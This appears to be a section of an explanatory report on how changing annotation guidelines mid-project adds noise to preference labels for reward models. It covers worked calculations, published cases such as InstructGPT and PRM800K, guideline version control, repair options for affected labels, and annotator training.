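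Modifying a guideline also turns correct labels into errors on pairs where the old and new versions require different answers. On those pairs, an annotator who applied the old rule correctly 95% of the time now has 95% of their labels wrong, while one who applied it correctly 80% of the time has 80% wrong. A developer who checks old labels against the new rule could therefore mistake the better annotator for the worse one.

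### A worked example

Suppose a developer collects one preference label for each of 10,000 pairs of responses and changes the guidelines after annotators have labelled 60% of the pairs. The old and new versions favour different responses in 8% of pairs. Annotators misapply whichever version they are using 10% of the time, and the pairs arrive in random order. The developer wants labels that follow the new version.

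| | Pairs | Labels that contradict version 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The versions agree | 9,200 | 920 | 10% |
| The versions disagree, labelled under version 1 | 480 | 432 | 90% |
| The versions disagree, labelled under version 2 | 320 | 32 | 10% |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 1,384 | 13.8% |

If everyone had worked under version 2 from the start, 10% of labels would have been wrong. The change raises this to about 13.8%, which many developers would accept. But on the 800 pairs that the change affects, 464 labels (58%) contradict the current rule, more than the 50% expected from random labels. The 48 correct labels in the second row are right only by accident. Annotators misapplied the old rule and, with only two responses to choose from, picked the one that is correct under the new rule.

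The same calculation works for other numbers. If e is the rate at which annotators misapply the guidelines, s the share of pairs labelled under the old version, and d the share on which the versions disagree, then

noise in the whole dataset = e + s × d × (1 − 2e)

noise on the affected pairs = e + s × (1 − 2e)

The overall figure looks small because it multiplies the damage by d, which is usually small. The second formula, for the affected pairs, does not include d, and it passes one half exactly when s does, as long as annotators apply the rules better than chance. So if annotators have labelled more than half the pairs when the rule changes, most labels on the affected pairs will contradict the new rule, however careful the annotators are. A change after the first 5% of pairs does much less damage, with 10.3% noise overall and 14% on the affected pairs.

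The usual quality checks may not reveal any of this. Inter-annotator agreement is 82% whether both annotators use version 1 or both use version 2. A check of 200 random labels against version 2 would find about 28 errors, instead of the 20 expected without the change. Chance alone can shift such a count by four or five, so the developer might see nothing unusual. Only about 16 of the 200 labels would come from affected pairs, but about nine of those would be wrong.

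Collecting more labels can reduce total noise while slightly increasing the contradiction with version 2. With three labels per pair and a majority vote, annotators' own errors fall from 10% to 2.8%, and total noise falls to 7.3%. On the affected pairs, however, the share of labels that contradict version 2 rises from 58% to 59%, because voting also removes mistakes that happened to agree with version 2.

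Real projects may have more label noise than the example, because pairs don't always arrive in random order. If the new rule concerns medical advice and all the medical prompts came in the first weeks, annotators labelled every affected pair under version 1. In that case, 90% of those labels contradict the current rule, and total noise is 16.4%.

If the developer had kept version 1 to the end, the labels would have had the same 16.4% noise, measured against what the developer now wants. So changing the guidelines was right. The harm comes from leaving the old labels as they are, because a reward model trained on both old and new labels gets contradictory examples of the same kind of pair. Relabelling the 480 affected pairs from the first period, less than 5% of the dataset, would bring noise back to 10%. To find them, the developer needs to know which version each label follows and which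 pairs the change affects.

### Changed instructions in InstructGPT

The 8% in the example is invented, and the InstructGPT project illustrates why a real figure is hard to obtain. Ouyang and colleagues report that they changed the instructions as they gave feedback and better understood what they wanted to measure. They also amended confusing or inconsistent text. Early on, annotators marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class.

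The questions about the prompts also changed. The researchers report that annotators marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as "ambiguous" and 7.9% of the test prompts as "intent unclear", which is a different field. The two figures are comparable only if the definition stayed the same when the name changed. Otherwise, the match is a coincidence.

The most consequential change was in the annotators' priorities. They put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but reversed that order in the final evaluations. The researchers say truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about, but they put helpfulness first in training so that they could leave some difficult design decisions to future work. They were exploring whether to have the model refuse certain requests, but a model trained to do so might also refuse innocent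 ones.

If a user asks how to get into a locked car, and one response explains the method while the other declines to help, an annotator following the training priorities would probably choose the explanation, while one following the evaluation priorities might choose the refusal. Both would have applied their instructions correctly. Under the evaluation instructions, annotators were still supposed to prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. The two sets of instructions would therefore lead to different choices on only some pairs. Counting those pairs would have required annotators to judge the same outputs under both sets.

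This change came between training and evaluation, unlike the one in the worked example. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and this result is a little more convincing because they were no longer judging by the priorities used to train the model. But the change also makes failures harder to interpret. If InstructGPT gave a helpful but harmful answer, the training may have gone wrong, or the model may have learned exactly what the training instructions specified.

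### How a new procedure changes labels

Developers can change how annotators work without changing what counts as a good answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes such a change during the building of PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels for individual steps in model-written maths solutions. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. In the first phase, they judged several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were negative. This was slow and repetitive. In the second phase, the researchers showed them complete solutions and ended the task at the first negative step.

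Between the first and second phases, the share of solutions that ended correctly fell from 85.1% to 13.2%, because the researchers began choosing solutions that had reached a wrong answer but scored highly with their current reward model. Yet the share of steps marked correct rose from 58.6% to 74.1%. The new procedure probably explains much of why the two shares moved in opposite directions. In the first phase, an annotator could give several negative labels at a single point in a solution, while in the second phase a whole solution could receive at most one.

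Annotation drift is a change over time in how annotators label items of the same kind. The rise from 58.6% to 74.1% isn't evidence of drift toward more lenient labeling, because annotators were judging different solutions and stopping at a different point.

Drift could still have occurred within the second phase for other reasons. To join, annotators now had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers also mixed test questions into the daily work, removed annotators whose quality slipped too far, and prepared teaching material on common mistakes. By the last of the ten collection rounds, the group may have contained different people with a different understanding of the task, even if the written rules had stayed the same.

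The change between phases had little effect on the dataset as a whole because the first phase produced only about 5% of the labels. Across both phases, 73.1% of steps were correct, close to the second-phase figure.

### Early and final rules side by side

Few projects publish their old rules beside the new ones. Dao, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *PrionNER*, do so for a dataset in which two annotators marked clinical terms in abstracts about prion diseases, a group of rare and fatal brain disorders. Six of the seven changes they list are:

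| Early practice | Final rule |
|---|---|
| "Brain" gets no label | "Brain" is an anatomical location |
| "Died" and "death" get no label | Both are complications |
| FLAIR and DWI, two kinds of MRI sequence, are imaging tests | Both are imaging sequences |
| Annotators mark the whole phrase "sensitivity of 61%" | Annotators mark only "61%" |
| "Heidenhain variant" gets no label | It is sporadic Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease |
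| Annotators divide "12 months after onset of symptoms" inconsistently | "12 months" is a duration and "onset of symptoms" a point in time |

Most of these changes are modifications, because they contradict labels that followed the early practice. The last is closer to a clarification, because annotators had no settled practice for it to contradict, though it must still conflict with some of their labels. The changes look small but could affect many labels, because anatomical locations are among the most common labels in the dataset, with 646 in the training set, and the word "brain" is common in abstracts about brain disease.

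Dao and colleagues updated the training labels to match the final decisions, but didn't keep copies of each annotator's earlier labels, so it would be difficult to work out how many labels each new rule changed.

In *The Causal News Corpus*, Tan, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues (2022) had annotators decide whether sentences from news about protests stated both a cause and its effect. They revised the guidelines after the early rounds. When a major change might affect earlier labels, a curator looked for the examples concerned and discussed them with all five annotators before correcting them. In total, 33 labels changed out of 3,559 sentences.

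This 0.9% is weak evidence that changing the guidelines does little damage. The guidelines stopped changing by the third of six rounds, so many of the 3,559 sentences were annotated under the final guidelines. The count also leaves out any affected sentence the curator missed.

It is also doubtful how far such counts apply to preference labels, because a developer who changes how annotators should weigh helpfulness against truthfulness will probably have more trouble finding the affected labels. A researcher can search a set of abstracts for the word "brain", but no search term finds the pairs in which the more helpful response is the less truthful one.

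### Agreement before and after a change

Research teams often measure agreement in several rounds while they revise their guidelines, and a rising series of scores looks like evidence that the revisions worked. *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (Jin, Jang and colleagues, 2022) reports such a series for ten annotators who sorted dark-web pages by topic. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two annotators labelled the psychological defences, such as denial or humour, that people used in emotional support conversations. The table also includes figures for trial outcomes and causal sentences from the projects by Zhou and Tan and their colleagues.

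| Task | Agreement in successive measurements | What changed besides the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of dark-web pages (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.67, 0.72, 0.88 | New pages, with group discussion after each round |
| Psychological defences (Cohen's kappa) | 0.496, 0.426, 0.642, 0.667 | New dialogues, with a meeting after each round |
| Outcomes of clinical trials (Cohen's kappa) | 0.748, 0.738 | A different collection of abstracts |
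| Causal sentences (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.30, 0.48, 0.26, 0.37, 0.49 | New sentences, smaller groups of annotators, and a much larger batch in the third measurement |

Each measurement used different items, so an easier batch could have raised agreement even if the guidelines were no better. For the trial outcomes, Zhou and colleagues measured agreement under version 1 on 360 abstracts from a general search, and under version 2 on 140 from an older dataset that concentrates on a few areas of medicine. The averages were similar, but the main annotator's agreement with one colleague rose from 0.733 to 0.760, while her agreement with the other fell from 0.764 to 0.713. Zhou and colleagues consider the version 2 changes crucial, and they may be right, but we can't tell from these figures whether the new text was clearer.

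Annotators also learn from practice and from each other. In the dark-web project, they discussed their disagreements after each batch of 50 pages, while the team revised the guidelines. Jin and colleagues credit the training sessions as a whole. The agreement scores don't support a more specific conclusion, because ten people who had talked through 100 pages together might have agreed just as well under the original guidelines. The researchers also give 0.88 as the agreement for their dataset of 10,000 pages, although it comes from the last 50 training pages. Each remaining page went to a single annotator, so nobody could measure whether agreement stayed that high.

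In the study of psychological defences, agreement (measured by kappa) fell by 0.07 after Na and colleagues simplified the procedure for judging each utterance, then rose by 0.22 in the third round, so whether the change seems to have helped depends on which rounds are compared. The drop could easily be due to chance, because each round had only about 115 utterances and a rough calculation from the label shares in the finished dataset gives a standard error of about 0.06 for each kappa. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise, but by then the annotators had also held another meeting and received an updated codebook, which could also explain it.

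Agreement can change a lot while the guidelines stay the same, as it did for the causal sentences, where alpha fell from 0.48 to 0.26. Tan and colleagues suggest that the larger batch reduced the annotators' focus, and they traced most of the drop to one person. Without that person's labels, alpha was 0.39. New guidelines introduced just before that round would have appeared to cause the drop.

#### Two more informative comparisons

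A team can learn more if it rewrites one part of the guidelines and uses the other parts for comparison. For *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues had two people label mistakes in learners' English, write feedback on each mistake, and highlight the words the feedback referred to. In "We put down the fire", for instance, one annotator might highlight "down" and the other "put down". The two highlights matched exactly in only 18% of cases in the first batch, so the researchers rewrote most of the highlighting guidelines, and in the second batch 52% matched.

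Over the same period, agreement rose by 6 percentage points on the type of mistake, 4 points on whether it broke a general rule of English, and 8 points on whether the feedback gave the correction outright. Practice and discussion presumably helped with all four judgments, so the much larger 33-point gain in highlighting suggests that the rewrite had an effect of its own.

This is the best evidence in any of these series that changing the text helped. But highlighting started far lower, so it had more room to improve, and the annotators may have discussed it more for that reason. Both annotators were also among the study's authors, and people who help write a rule find it easier to follow. The result may also apply less to preference labels, since few rules for them can be as simple as "highlight the whole phrasal verb".

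Fonseca and Cohen (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?*, had three annotators label sentences in company reports by the kind of resource they described, such as financial or human capital. After the first report, the researchers improved the guidelines and gave each annotator individual feedback. On the second report, weighted kappa rose from 0.27 to 0.45 between annotators 1 and 2 and from 0.35 to 0.60 between annotators 1 and 3, but stayed at 0.35 between annotators 2 and 3.

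Fonseca and Cohen take the rise as a sign that the new guidelines worked. But all three annotators received the new text, and only the pairs that included annotator 1 improved. That pattern would also appear if annotator 1 had misunderstood something and the individual feedback corrected it. Even this explanation is uncertain, because the reports also came from different companies, a drinks maker and an oil producer.

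### A trial that isolates the guidelines

Researchers can measure the effect of the guideline text alone only if they have the same items labelled under both versions and assign annotators to versions at random. Without random assignment, differences between the annotators can also affect the labels. The 140 abstracts that Zhou and colleagues labelled under version 2 already had labels from the older dataset, which used different guidelines. The two sets of labels shared 606 outcomes, while 650 appeared only in the new set and 695 only in the old one. A model trained on the new project's labels scored 0.76 out of 1 against the new labels for these abstracts and 0.34 against the old ones. The guidelines must account for some of this disagreement, but the annotators were different too. The older dataset used crowd workers for its training labels and medical experts for its test labels.

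The experiments on hate speech and building entrances described earlier had both features, and a trial for preference labels could follow the same plan. Researchers might take 1,000 pairs, recruit 60 people who have seen neither version of the guidelines, and randomly assign half of them to each version. The two groups would train for the same length of time and have no contact with each other. Each group would label every pair three times.

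The researchers could then compare agreement within the groups and between them. With the numbers from the worked example, two annotators in the same group agree on 82% of pairs, and two from different groups agree on 76.9%. If both groups make errors at the same rate and independently, the share of pairs on which the versions really disagree is

d = (agreement within groups − agreement between groups) / (2 × agreement within groups − 1)

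This gives (0.820 − 0.769) / 0.64, or 8%. The trial would recover the one number that the InstructGPT papers and similar reports leave unknown.

Because annotators can share a misreading, the researchers also need a standard of correctness to tell which version is clearer. If they marked both groups against version 2, they would repeat the weakness of the building-entrance experiment, because the version 1 group would be marked wrong for following its instructions. A fairer test is to have the people who wrote each version judge how often its group applied it correctly. Counting labelling errors cannot show whether version 2 gives the right instructions.

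A third group could start under version 1 and switch to version 2 halfway through, as happens in real projects. If its members' later labels agreed with the version 2 group's labels less often than people in the version 2 group agreed with each other, some of the annotators who switched would probably still be applying the old rule. The earlier experiments couldn't detect this, because each person saw only one set of instructions.

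Language models make a cheaper trial possible, since they can label the same sentences repeatedly without practice or discussion. Fonseca and Cohen did this with models available in 2023 and found that adding definitions to a list of labels consistently improved the results. But when they swapped the definitions, only the larger models applied the new meanings, and only to a limited extent. Newer models may do better, but a model that keeps applying a word's ordinary meaning is a poor substitute for an annotator learning a changed rule.

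Cost is the main obstacle to a trial with people. Neither Ouyang and colleagues nor Lightman and colleagues set up their changes as an experiment, and Lightman and colleagues say that collecting data was too expensive for them to test at full scale how best to select solutions. The two-group trial described above needs 6,000 labels, more than half as many as the whole dataset in the worked example. It could be much smaller if researchers mostly chose pairs on which they expected the guideline versions to differ, since a random 1,000 pairs would include only about 80 of these. They shouldn't save money by using only a few annotators, because one unusual person could then decide the result, as nearly happened with the causal sentences.

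## Keeping guidelines under version control

Few developers will pay to test every guideline revision, but any developer can record which guideline version each label follows. When they later change a rule, they can use that record to find and correct the affected labels.

Most published advice on versioning guidelines comes from practitioners. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) drew on a workshop of more than 30 experienced annotation managers at Bloomberg, the financial data company, who rated the importance of each recommendation. The guide distinguishes clarifications ("updates") from modifications.

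Two vendors give similar advice: Mercor in *Writing great instructions*, a page for its customers, and Argilla, which makes annotation software, in *Changing Guidelines*, an article on its website by Elvira Astoreca (2024). Both companies have a commercial interest in annotation projects, and neither page reports any data.

### Releasing a new version

The recommendations combine into the following procedure.

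1. Freeze the guidelines and give them a number. Tseng and colleagues recommend that one person own the document, so that it doesn't contradict itself. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose software-style version numbers for driving data, such as 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and Mercor suggests the same format. A convenient convention is to raise the second digit for a clarification and the first for a modification.

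2. Log each change with its date, the old and new wording, and the reason. The reason helps the owner decide later whether a rule should cover a new case. In Peng and colleagues' template, every rule has a rationale. For example, annotators add a "wheelchair" label to some road users because they move more slowly than others in the "rider" class, and the car has to predict their speed.

3. Decide whether the change is a clarification or a modification. To find out, the owner should check some relevant old labels against the new text. If annotators make errors on 10% of items, about five in 50 labels will conflict with it anyway, but 12 conflicts would be hard to put down to chance. Tseng and colleagues want managers to show even clarifications to everyone responsible for the project before release, in case someone foresees a problem. Modifications need explicit approval from all of them,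 because reviewing or discarding old labels costs time and money.

4. Test the new text. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) warns that revisions can have unintended side effects and that no standard procedure exists for checking guideline documents. Developers could borrow one from software, where programmers rerun old tests after every change. They would keep a few dozen items with settled answers, have people label them under the new text, and look for answers that changed when they shouldn't have.

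5. Release the version to all annotators at once, in writing, with an effective date. According to Tseng and colleagues, the notice should summarise the changes and say where in the document to find them. Annotators shouldn't keep their own copies, which go out of date. Elvira Astoreca suggests a fixed release day each week, so that everyone knows when big changes take effect. The drawback is that annotators may spend several days applying a rule that the developer already knows is wrong, unless the manager holds back the affected items.

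6. Confirm that annotators have read and understood the changes. A ticked box shows only that someone opened the notice. When Zhou and colleagues finished version 1 of their guidelines for clinical trial outcomes, they had the annotators label eight more abstracts to make sure that everyone understood it. Peng and colleagues require retraining for all active annotators after each major version. For preference labels, the most useful test items are pairs on which the two versions favour different responses, because an annotator who still applies the old rule will get them wrong.

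7. Store the version number with every label. Peng and colleagues attach it to each batch. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, requires project staff to be able to trace every label to its guideline version, and to give every major rule change a date and a scope. A number on each label is safer than one on each batch, because annotators may be halfway through a batch when the new version takes effect.

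### The label record

Suppose Ben labelled the PostgreSQL pair under version 1.0, and the developer then added the rule that annotators should take such prompts literally. Someone else labels the pair again under version 2.0. The two records might look like this:

| Field | Original label | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Label number | 51207 | 88213 |
| Pair number | 4127 | 4127 |
| Response shown as A | Self-description | Command prompt |
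| Preference | A, slightly better | A, better |
| Annotator code | 31 | 58 |
| Guideline version | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Rule applied | 1: prefer the more helpful response | 1a: take the prompt literally |
| Opened | 3 March, 10:42 | 21 April, 15:08 |
| Submitted | 3 March, 10:45 | 21 April, 15:10 |
| Replaces label | None | 51207 |

Both annotators chose A, but the labelling tool had shuffled the order, so they chose different responses. Without the third field, their labels would seem to agree. The opening time shows which guideline version was current when the annotator started an item that was still open on release day.

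A label assigned under a new rule doesn't overwrite the original, because otherwise nobody could later count how many labels the rule changed. Dao and colleagues had this problem with their labels for prion diseases.

Mercor warns that without version numbers, managers may penalise annotators for "mistakes that weren't mistakes when the data was produced", and old data may enter training unnoticed.

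Some companies have run into these problems. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports further results from the interviews about automated driving. A head of research at a supplier recalled that their team couldn't trace which annotation version had caused which issue, and wanted to know "which batch followed which version of the rules". In the companion paper by Saeeda and colleagues, another interviewee said that teams labelling data in-house may share details in meetings without writing them down, and that people easily forget them.

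### Finding the affected labels

Stollenwerk, Öhman and colleagues write in *Text Annotation Handbook* (2023) that if a project changes its guidelines late, it has to correct all the earlier data to match. A developer can usually narrow the search for labels that need correcting. They can use the version field to exclude labels that already follow the new guidelines. For the rest, Elvira Astoreca suggests filtering by response, searching for keywords, and searching for items similar to a known example, all of which Argilla's software offers.

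Keyword searches rarely find the preference pairs that a new rule could affect, so a developer might instead have a language model read every old pair and flag the affected ones. The model should also flag doubtful cases. People can then check a random sample of the unflagged pairs to estimate how many affected pairs it missed.

In the worked example from the previous section, annotators had labelled 6,000 of 10,000 pairs when the rule changed, and the two versions favoured different responses in 480 of those 6,000. Suppose the search flags 900 of the 6,000 pairs, including 450 of the 480. The developer sees the 900 but doesn't know that the versions disagree on half of them.

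The developer can get an estimate from an overlap set, which has labels under both versions. To build one, the developer picks 150 of the flagged pairs at random and asks annotators who haven't seen them to label them under version 2. The stored labels serve as the version 1 labels, so each pair needs only one new label.

Counting the labels that changed would overstate the disagreement between versions. If annotators err 10% of the time, two labels for the same pair differ in 18% of cases even when both follow the same version. The formula for the two-group trial corrects for this. If the new labels match the stored ones on 75 of the 150 pairs, agreement between versions is 50%, and the share of flagged pairs on which the versions disagree is

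(0.82 − 0.50) / 0.64 = 50%

With 150 pairs, this estimate is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. It also relies on the 82% agreement within a version, which may be too high for flagged pairs if they are harder than average. If annotators' habits have drifted since they recorded the old labels, part of the apparent disagreement will come from that drift. Collecting some fresh labels under version 1 would help with the last two problems.

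### Choosing a repair

The easiest way to update old labels is to convert them by rule, without anyone looking at the items again. Stollenwerk and colleagues point out that this works when a project drops a class, folds it into another or merges two, because each old label then has only one possible outcome. It doesn't work when a project splits a class in two, since the old label doesn't show which new class an item belongs to. For preference labels, a developer can convert ratings on a scale with several strengths to a plain choice between A and B, but can't recover the strengths from a plain choice.

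A new rule about which response is better is harder to handle. With only two responses, the developer could reverse the old labels, but only on pairs where the guideline versions disagree. The search doesn't identify those pairs exactly. The developer can instead relabel the flagged pairs, give them less weight in training, or discard them.

The table compares these repairs for the 900 flagged pairs, at $3 per new label. At that price, the original dataset cost $30,000. The last column covers only pairs on which the versions disagree. The figures leave out the improvement from the 150 overlap labels, which the developer keeps in any case.

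| Repair | New labelling cost | Wrong labels, whole dataset | Wrong labels, affected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the labels alone | $0 | 13.8% | 58% |
| Reverse every flagged label | $0 | 13.8% | 13% |
| Count each flagged label as a quarter | $0 | 11.2% | 35% |
| Discard the flagged pairs | $0 | 10.3% | 17% |
| Relabel the flagged pairs | $2,700 | 10.2% | 13% |

Reversing every flagged label corrects the 450 pairs on which the versions disagree but introduces errors in the other 450, so overall noise stays the same. Reversal is attractive only if the search is precise. If the versions disagreed on 95% of the flagged pairs, reversing them all would leave 14% of those labels wrong at no cost, compared with 10% after relabelling.

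Discarding removes 450 of the 800 affected pairs, though its result in the third column is almost as good as relabelling's. The developer changed the rule because these pairs mattered, and discarding would leave the reward model only 350 examples to learn the new rule from. Relabelling keeps all 800 pairs for about 9% of the original labelling cost. The $2,700 already includes the $450 for the overlap set.

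Relabelling is less attractive if correcting a label costs more than making a new one. An interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as proper labelling would have. That is one person's estimate for driving data, but if the same ratio applied here, correcting the 900 pairs at $9 each would cost $8,100. The developer would do better to discard them and spend $2,700 on 900 new pairs of the same kind, if suitable prompts were easy to find.

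When there isn't time to review everything, Elvira Astoreca recommends updating the test set to match the new version first and tolerating more noise in the training set. This order makes sense because noisy test labels make it hard to tell whether the model has learned the new rule. In the example, a reward model that applied version 2 perfectly would match only 42% of the unrepaired labels on the affected pairs. If the test set is a random 500 of the 10,000 pairs, about 45 of them are flagged, and relabelling those costs $135.

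The developer then has to retest earlier models before comparing them with new ones. Stollenwerk and colleagues say the same about redrawing a test set, because scores on the old and new sets aren't comparable.

Elvira Astoreca also suggests giving more weight to recent labels in training, which is simple but wasteful. Counting each of the 6,000 old labels as a quarter of a label would leave 11.7% noise and lose the equivalent of 4,500 labels. Reducing the weight of only the 900 flagged pairs would leave 11.2% noise and lose the equivalent of 675. Weighting by date is therefore a fallback for projects that can't identify which old labels a change affects.

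### Recording the rule behind each label

A developer could avoid some relabelling by asking annotators which rule applies to an item instead of which label it should get. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri and colleagues call this guideline-centred annotation. Annotators see a list of rules without the final labels and mark the rules that fit each item. A program then computes the labels from a separate table that assigns a label to each rule. To change a rule's label later, the researchers edit the table and run the program again.

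Preference labels would need an extra step, because rules can favour different responses. For the prompt about getting into a locked car, annotators might record that a helpfulness rule favours the explanation and a harmlessness rule favours the refusal. The developer would then decide which rule takes priority. If OpenAI had collected its InstructGPT labels this way, it could have reversed its priorities and recomputed many of the preferences without any relabelling.

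Some preferences would still have needed human judgment, because the right choice under the evaluation instructions sometimes depended on how much better one response was. A list of rules doesn't show the size of that difference, so annotators would have had to record it as well.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method with four people who labelled 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. One pair worked in the usual way, and the other pair chose among 12 rules.

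| | Usual labelling | Guideline-centred annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the final label (alpha), first 100 sentences | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Agreement on the final label (alpha), second 100 sentences | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Agreement on the rules (alpha), first 100 sentences | Not recorded | 0.29 |
| Agreement on the rules (alpha), second 100 sentences | Not recorded | 0.39 |
| Average time per 100 sentences | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

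Ruggeri and colleagues regard the agreement on final labels as comparable across groups, but with two people in each group, the experiment couldn't have detected a modest difference. The annotators who chose rules disagreed about them in 115 cases. In 66 of those, their choices still led to the same final label, so ordinary labels would have hidden the disagreement. In most of the 66 cases, the annotators had no rule in common.

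Those 66 cases show that annotators can agree on a label for different reasons, which limits how far a developer can trust recomputed labels. Suppose two annotators both marked a sentence as subjective, one because of rule 2 and the other because of rule 5. If the researchers decide that rule 5 should lead to "objective", the new label depends on which annotator they follow. Recomputing the labels then exposes the annotators' original disagreement, and someone has to look at the sentence again.

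The annotators who worked in the usual way reported relying more on their own criteria and consulting the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. This may be harmless if they had learned the rules well, but their labels don't show whether they had. Ruggeri and colleagues say that asking for both the rule and the label wouldn't fully solve this, because annotators could choose the label first and then look for a rule to justify it.

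The extra time is a serious drawback. At the speeds in this study, an ordinary project could label every sentence twice, taking 120 minutes per 100 sentences, and still finish sooner than a guideline-centred one. The guideline-centred method would save time only if the ordinary project had to relabel everything at least twice, whereas the developer in the worked example had to relabel 9% of the pairs once. So the better reason to adopt the method is to find out where annotators misapply the guidelines.

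The method also assumes that the rules stay fixed, but Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that they often change in real projects. If a team rewrites a rule, a program can list the items on which annotators relied on it, but people still have to judge those items again. A new rule is harder to handle because it doesn't appear in any old record. A compromise that takes less work might be to record rules only for a sample of items, or only where annotators find the choice difficult.

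### Whether versioning reduces noise

No published study seems to have measured how version control itself affects label noise. Peng and colleagues came closest when they compared their proposal with 44 causes of annotation errors, mostly drawn from the interviews about automated driving. The proposal includes an agreement that customers and annotation companies fill in before labelling starts. This agreement addresses 29 of the 44 causes, and version control is one of its six sections.

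But Peng and colleagues have not yet tried the agreement in real annotation projects, though they plan to. They judged for themselves which causes it would address, and they acknowledge that their judgments may reflect their own bias rather than how it would perform in use. Saeeda and colleagues based their recommendation of version control on interviews, which show that practitioners want it but don't measure how many errors it would prevent.

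A version number improves label accuracy only when someone uses it to find and repair old labels. In the worked example, a developer without version numbers would have to search all 10,000 pairs, and the search would flag about 1,500 instead of 900. The extra 600 already follow version 2, but relabelling them too would raise the cost from $2,700 to $4,500.

Version numbers are most useful when some annotators switched to new guidelines late, or when a project used several versions at once. If every annotator had switched on the same day, submission dates would be nearly as useful. A study could measure the benefit of version numbers by giving two teams the same repair budget and the same dataset labeled under several guideline versions, providing the version numbers to only one team, and comparing the noise that remained.

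### Public documents, law and standards

OpenAI publishes some of its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec, which Mercor recommends to its customers as a model style guide. When OpenAI released the first version in May 2024, it said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and annotators producing RLHF data. It had not yet used the document in that form, although parts of it came from earlier RLHF instructions. Later versions are also dated, so outsiders can see which rules changed, but they can't tell which version an annotator was following when labelling a particular pair.

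Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require companies to manage the data for high-risk AI systems properly, including its annotation and labelling, once the Act's rules for those systems apply. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover labelling procedures where relevant. Neither mentions guideline versions, but a company that changed its guidelines partway through labelling would struggle to describe its procedure accurately without a record of them. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so preference labels for a general chat assistant may fall outside these rules.

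Two recent standards deal with annotation more directly. ISO/IEC 5259-4, a standard on data quality for machine learning, includes guidance on organising the labelling of training data. China's GB/T 45674-2025 covers security in data annotation for generative AI. Companies in the interviews by Saeeda and colleagues often combined the ISO/IEC 5259 series with their own procedures. But one research engineer complained in the companion paper that every company follows its own guidelines and that datasets sometimes arrive without information about how annotators labelled them.

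Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so a developer who buys labels should put the version number in the contract. The sample agreement by Peng and colleagues does this and requires every delivered batch to identify the guidelines that annotators used.

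## Training, testing and selecting annotators

Labels can be noisy even when the guidelines are clear and every change to them is recorded, because annotators may apply them incorrectly. Developers therefore test people before hiring them, train them, check their work and remove those who do badly. Agreement between annotators usually rises as a result. But it also rises when developers discard labels that disagree, so higher agreement doesn't show that anyone has learned to label better.

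### From recruitment to live work

A full sequence for training, testing and selecting annotators has seven steps. In one, the calibration round, all annotators label the same batch separately and then discuss their disagreements. Another step mixes gold items, whose labels the developer fixed in advance, into the annotators' ordinary work, ideally without them knowing which items are tests.

| Step | What happens | What it can catch | What it misses |
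|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test | Applicants label sample items before the developer hires them | Missing skills, such as weak English | Carelessness that begins after hiring |
| Introductory course | New annotators study the guidelines and worked examples | Misreadings that the teachers expected | Gaps in the guidelines that nobody has noticed |
| Qualification | Annotators label items with known answers | Misunderstandings of the rules in the test | Lucky passes, and errors in the known answers |
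| Calibration round | Annotators compare their labels and discuss them | Private rules that differ between people | A misreading that everyone shares |
| Gold items | Annotators label hidden test items during live work | Lapses of attention | Errors on hard items, if the gold items are easy |
| Review | A second person checks finished labels | Individual mistakes | Mistakes that the reviewer would also make |
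| Removal | The developer drops annotators who do badly | Random noise from a few careless people | Systematic noise that most annotators share |

Ana and Ben, who read the PostgreSQL prompt differently, would both pass an English test and a course that never mentioned role-play. A calibration round would expose their disagreement if the batch contained such a prompt. If everyone in the group shared Ben's reading, the round wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a gold item labelled by the guideline writers could.

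The best-documented examples are now several years old. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes how NVIDIA and the labelling company Scale AI prepared about 200 annotators in the United States to rate model responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. Candidates completed trial assignments, including an English assessment, then took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. The guidelines defined every rating level and included worked examples. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and NVIDIA ran its own checks on what Scale AI delivered.

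Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose annotators for InstructGPT in 2022. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five AI companies have published about this work, the test mainly measured how much applicants agreed with the researchers on which content was sensitive and how to rank outputs. In the same year, Anthropic selected the most prolific workers from a pool of qualified crowd workers. It didn't filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality, and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

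Companies have since become less open. Chalkidis found few details about how they select and train annotators, and OpenAI added nothing on the subject in its documents for GPT-4 and the later models in the survey.

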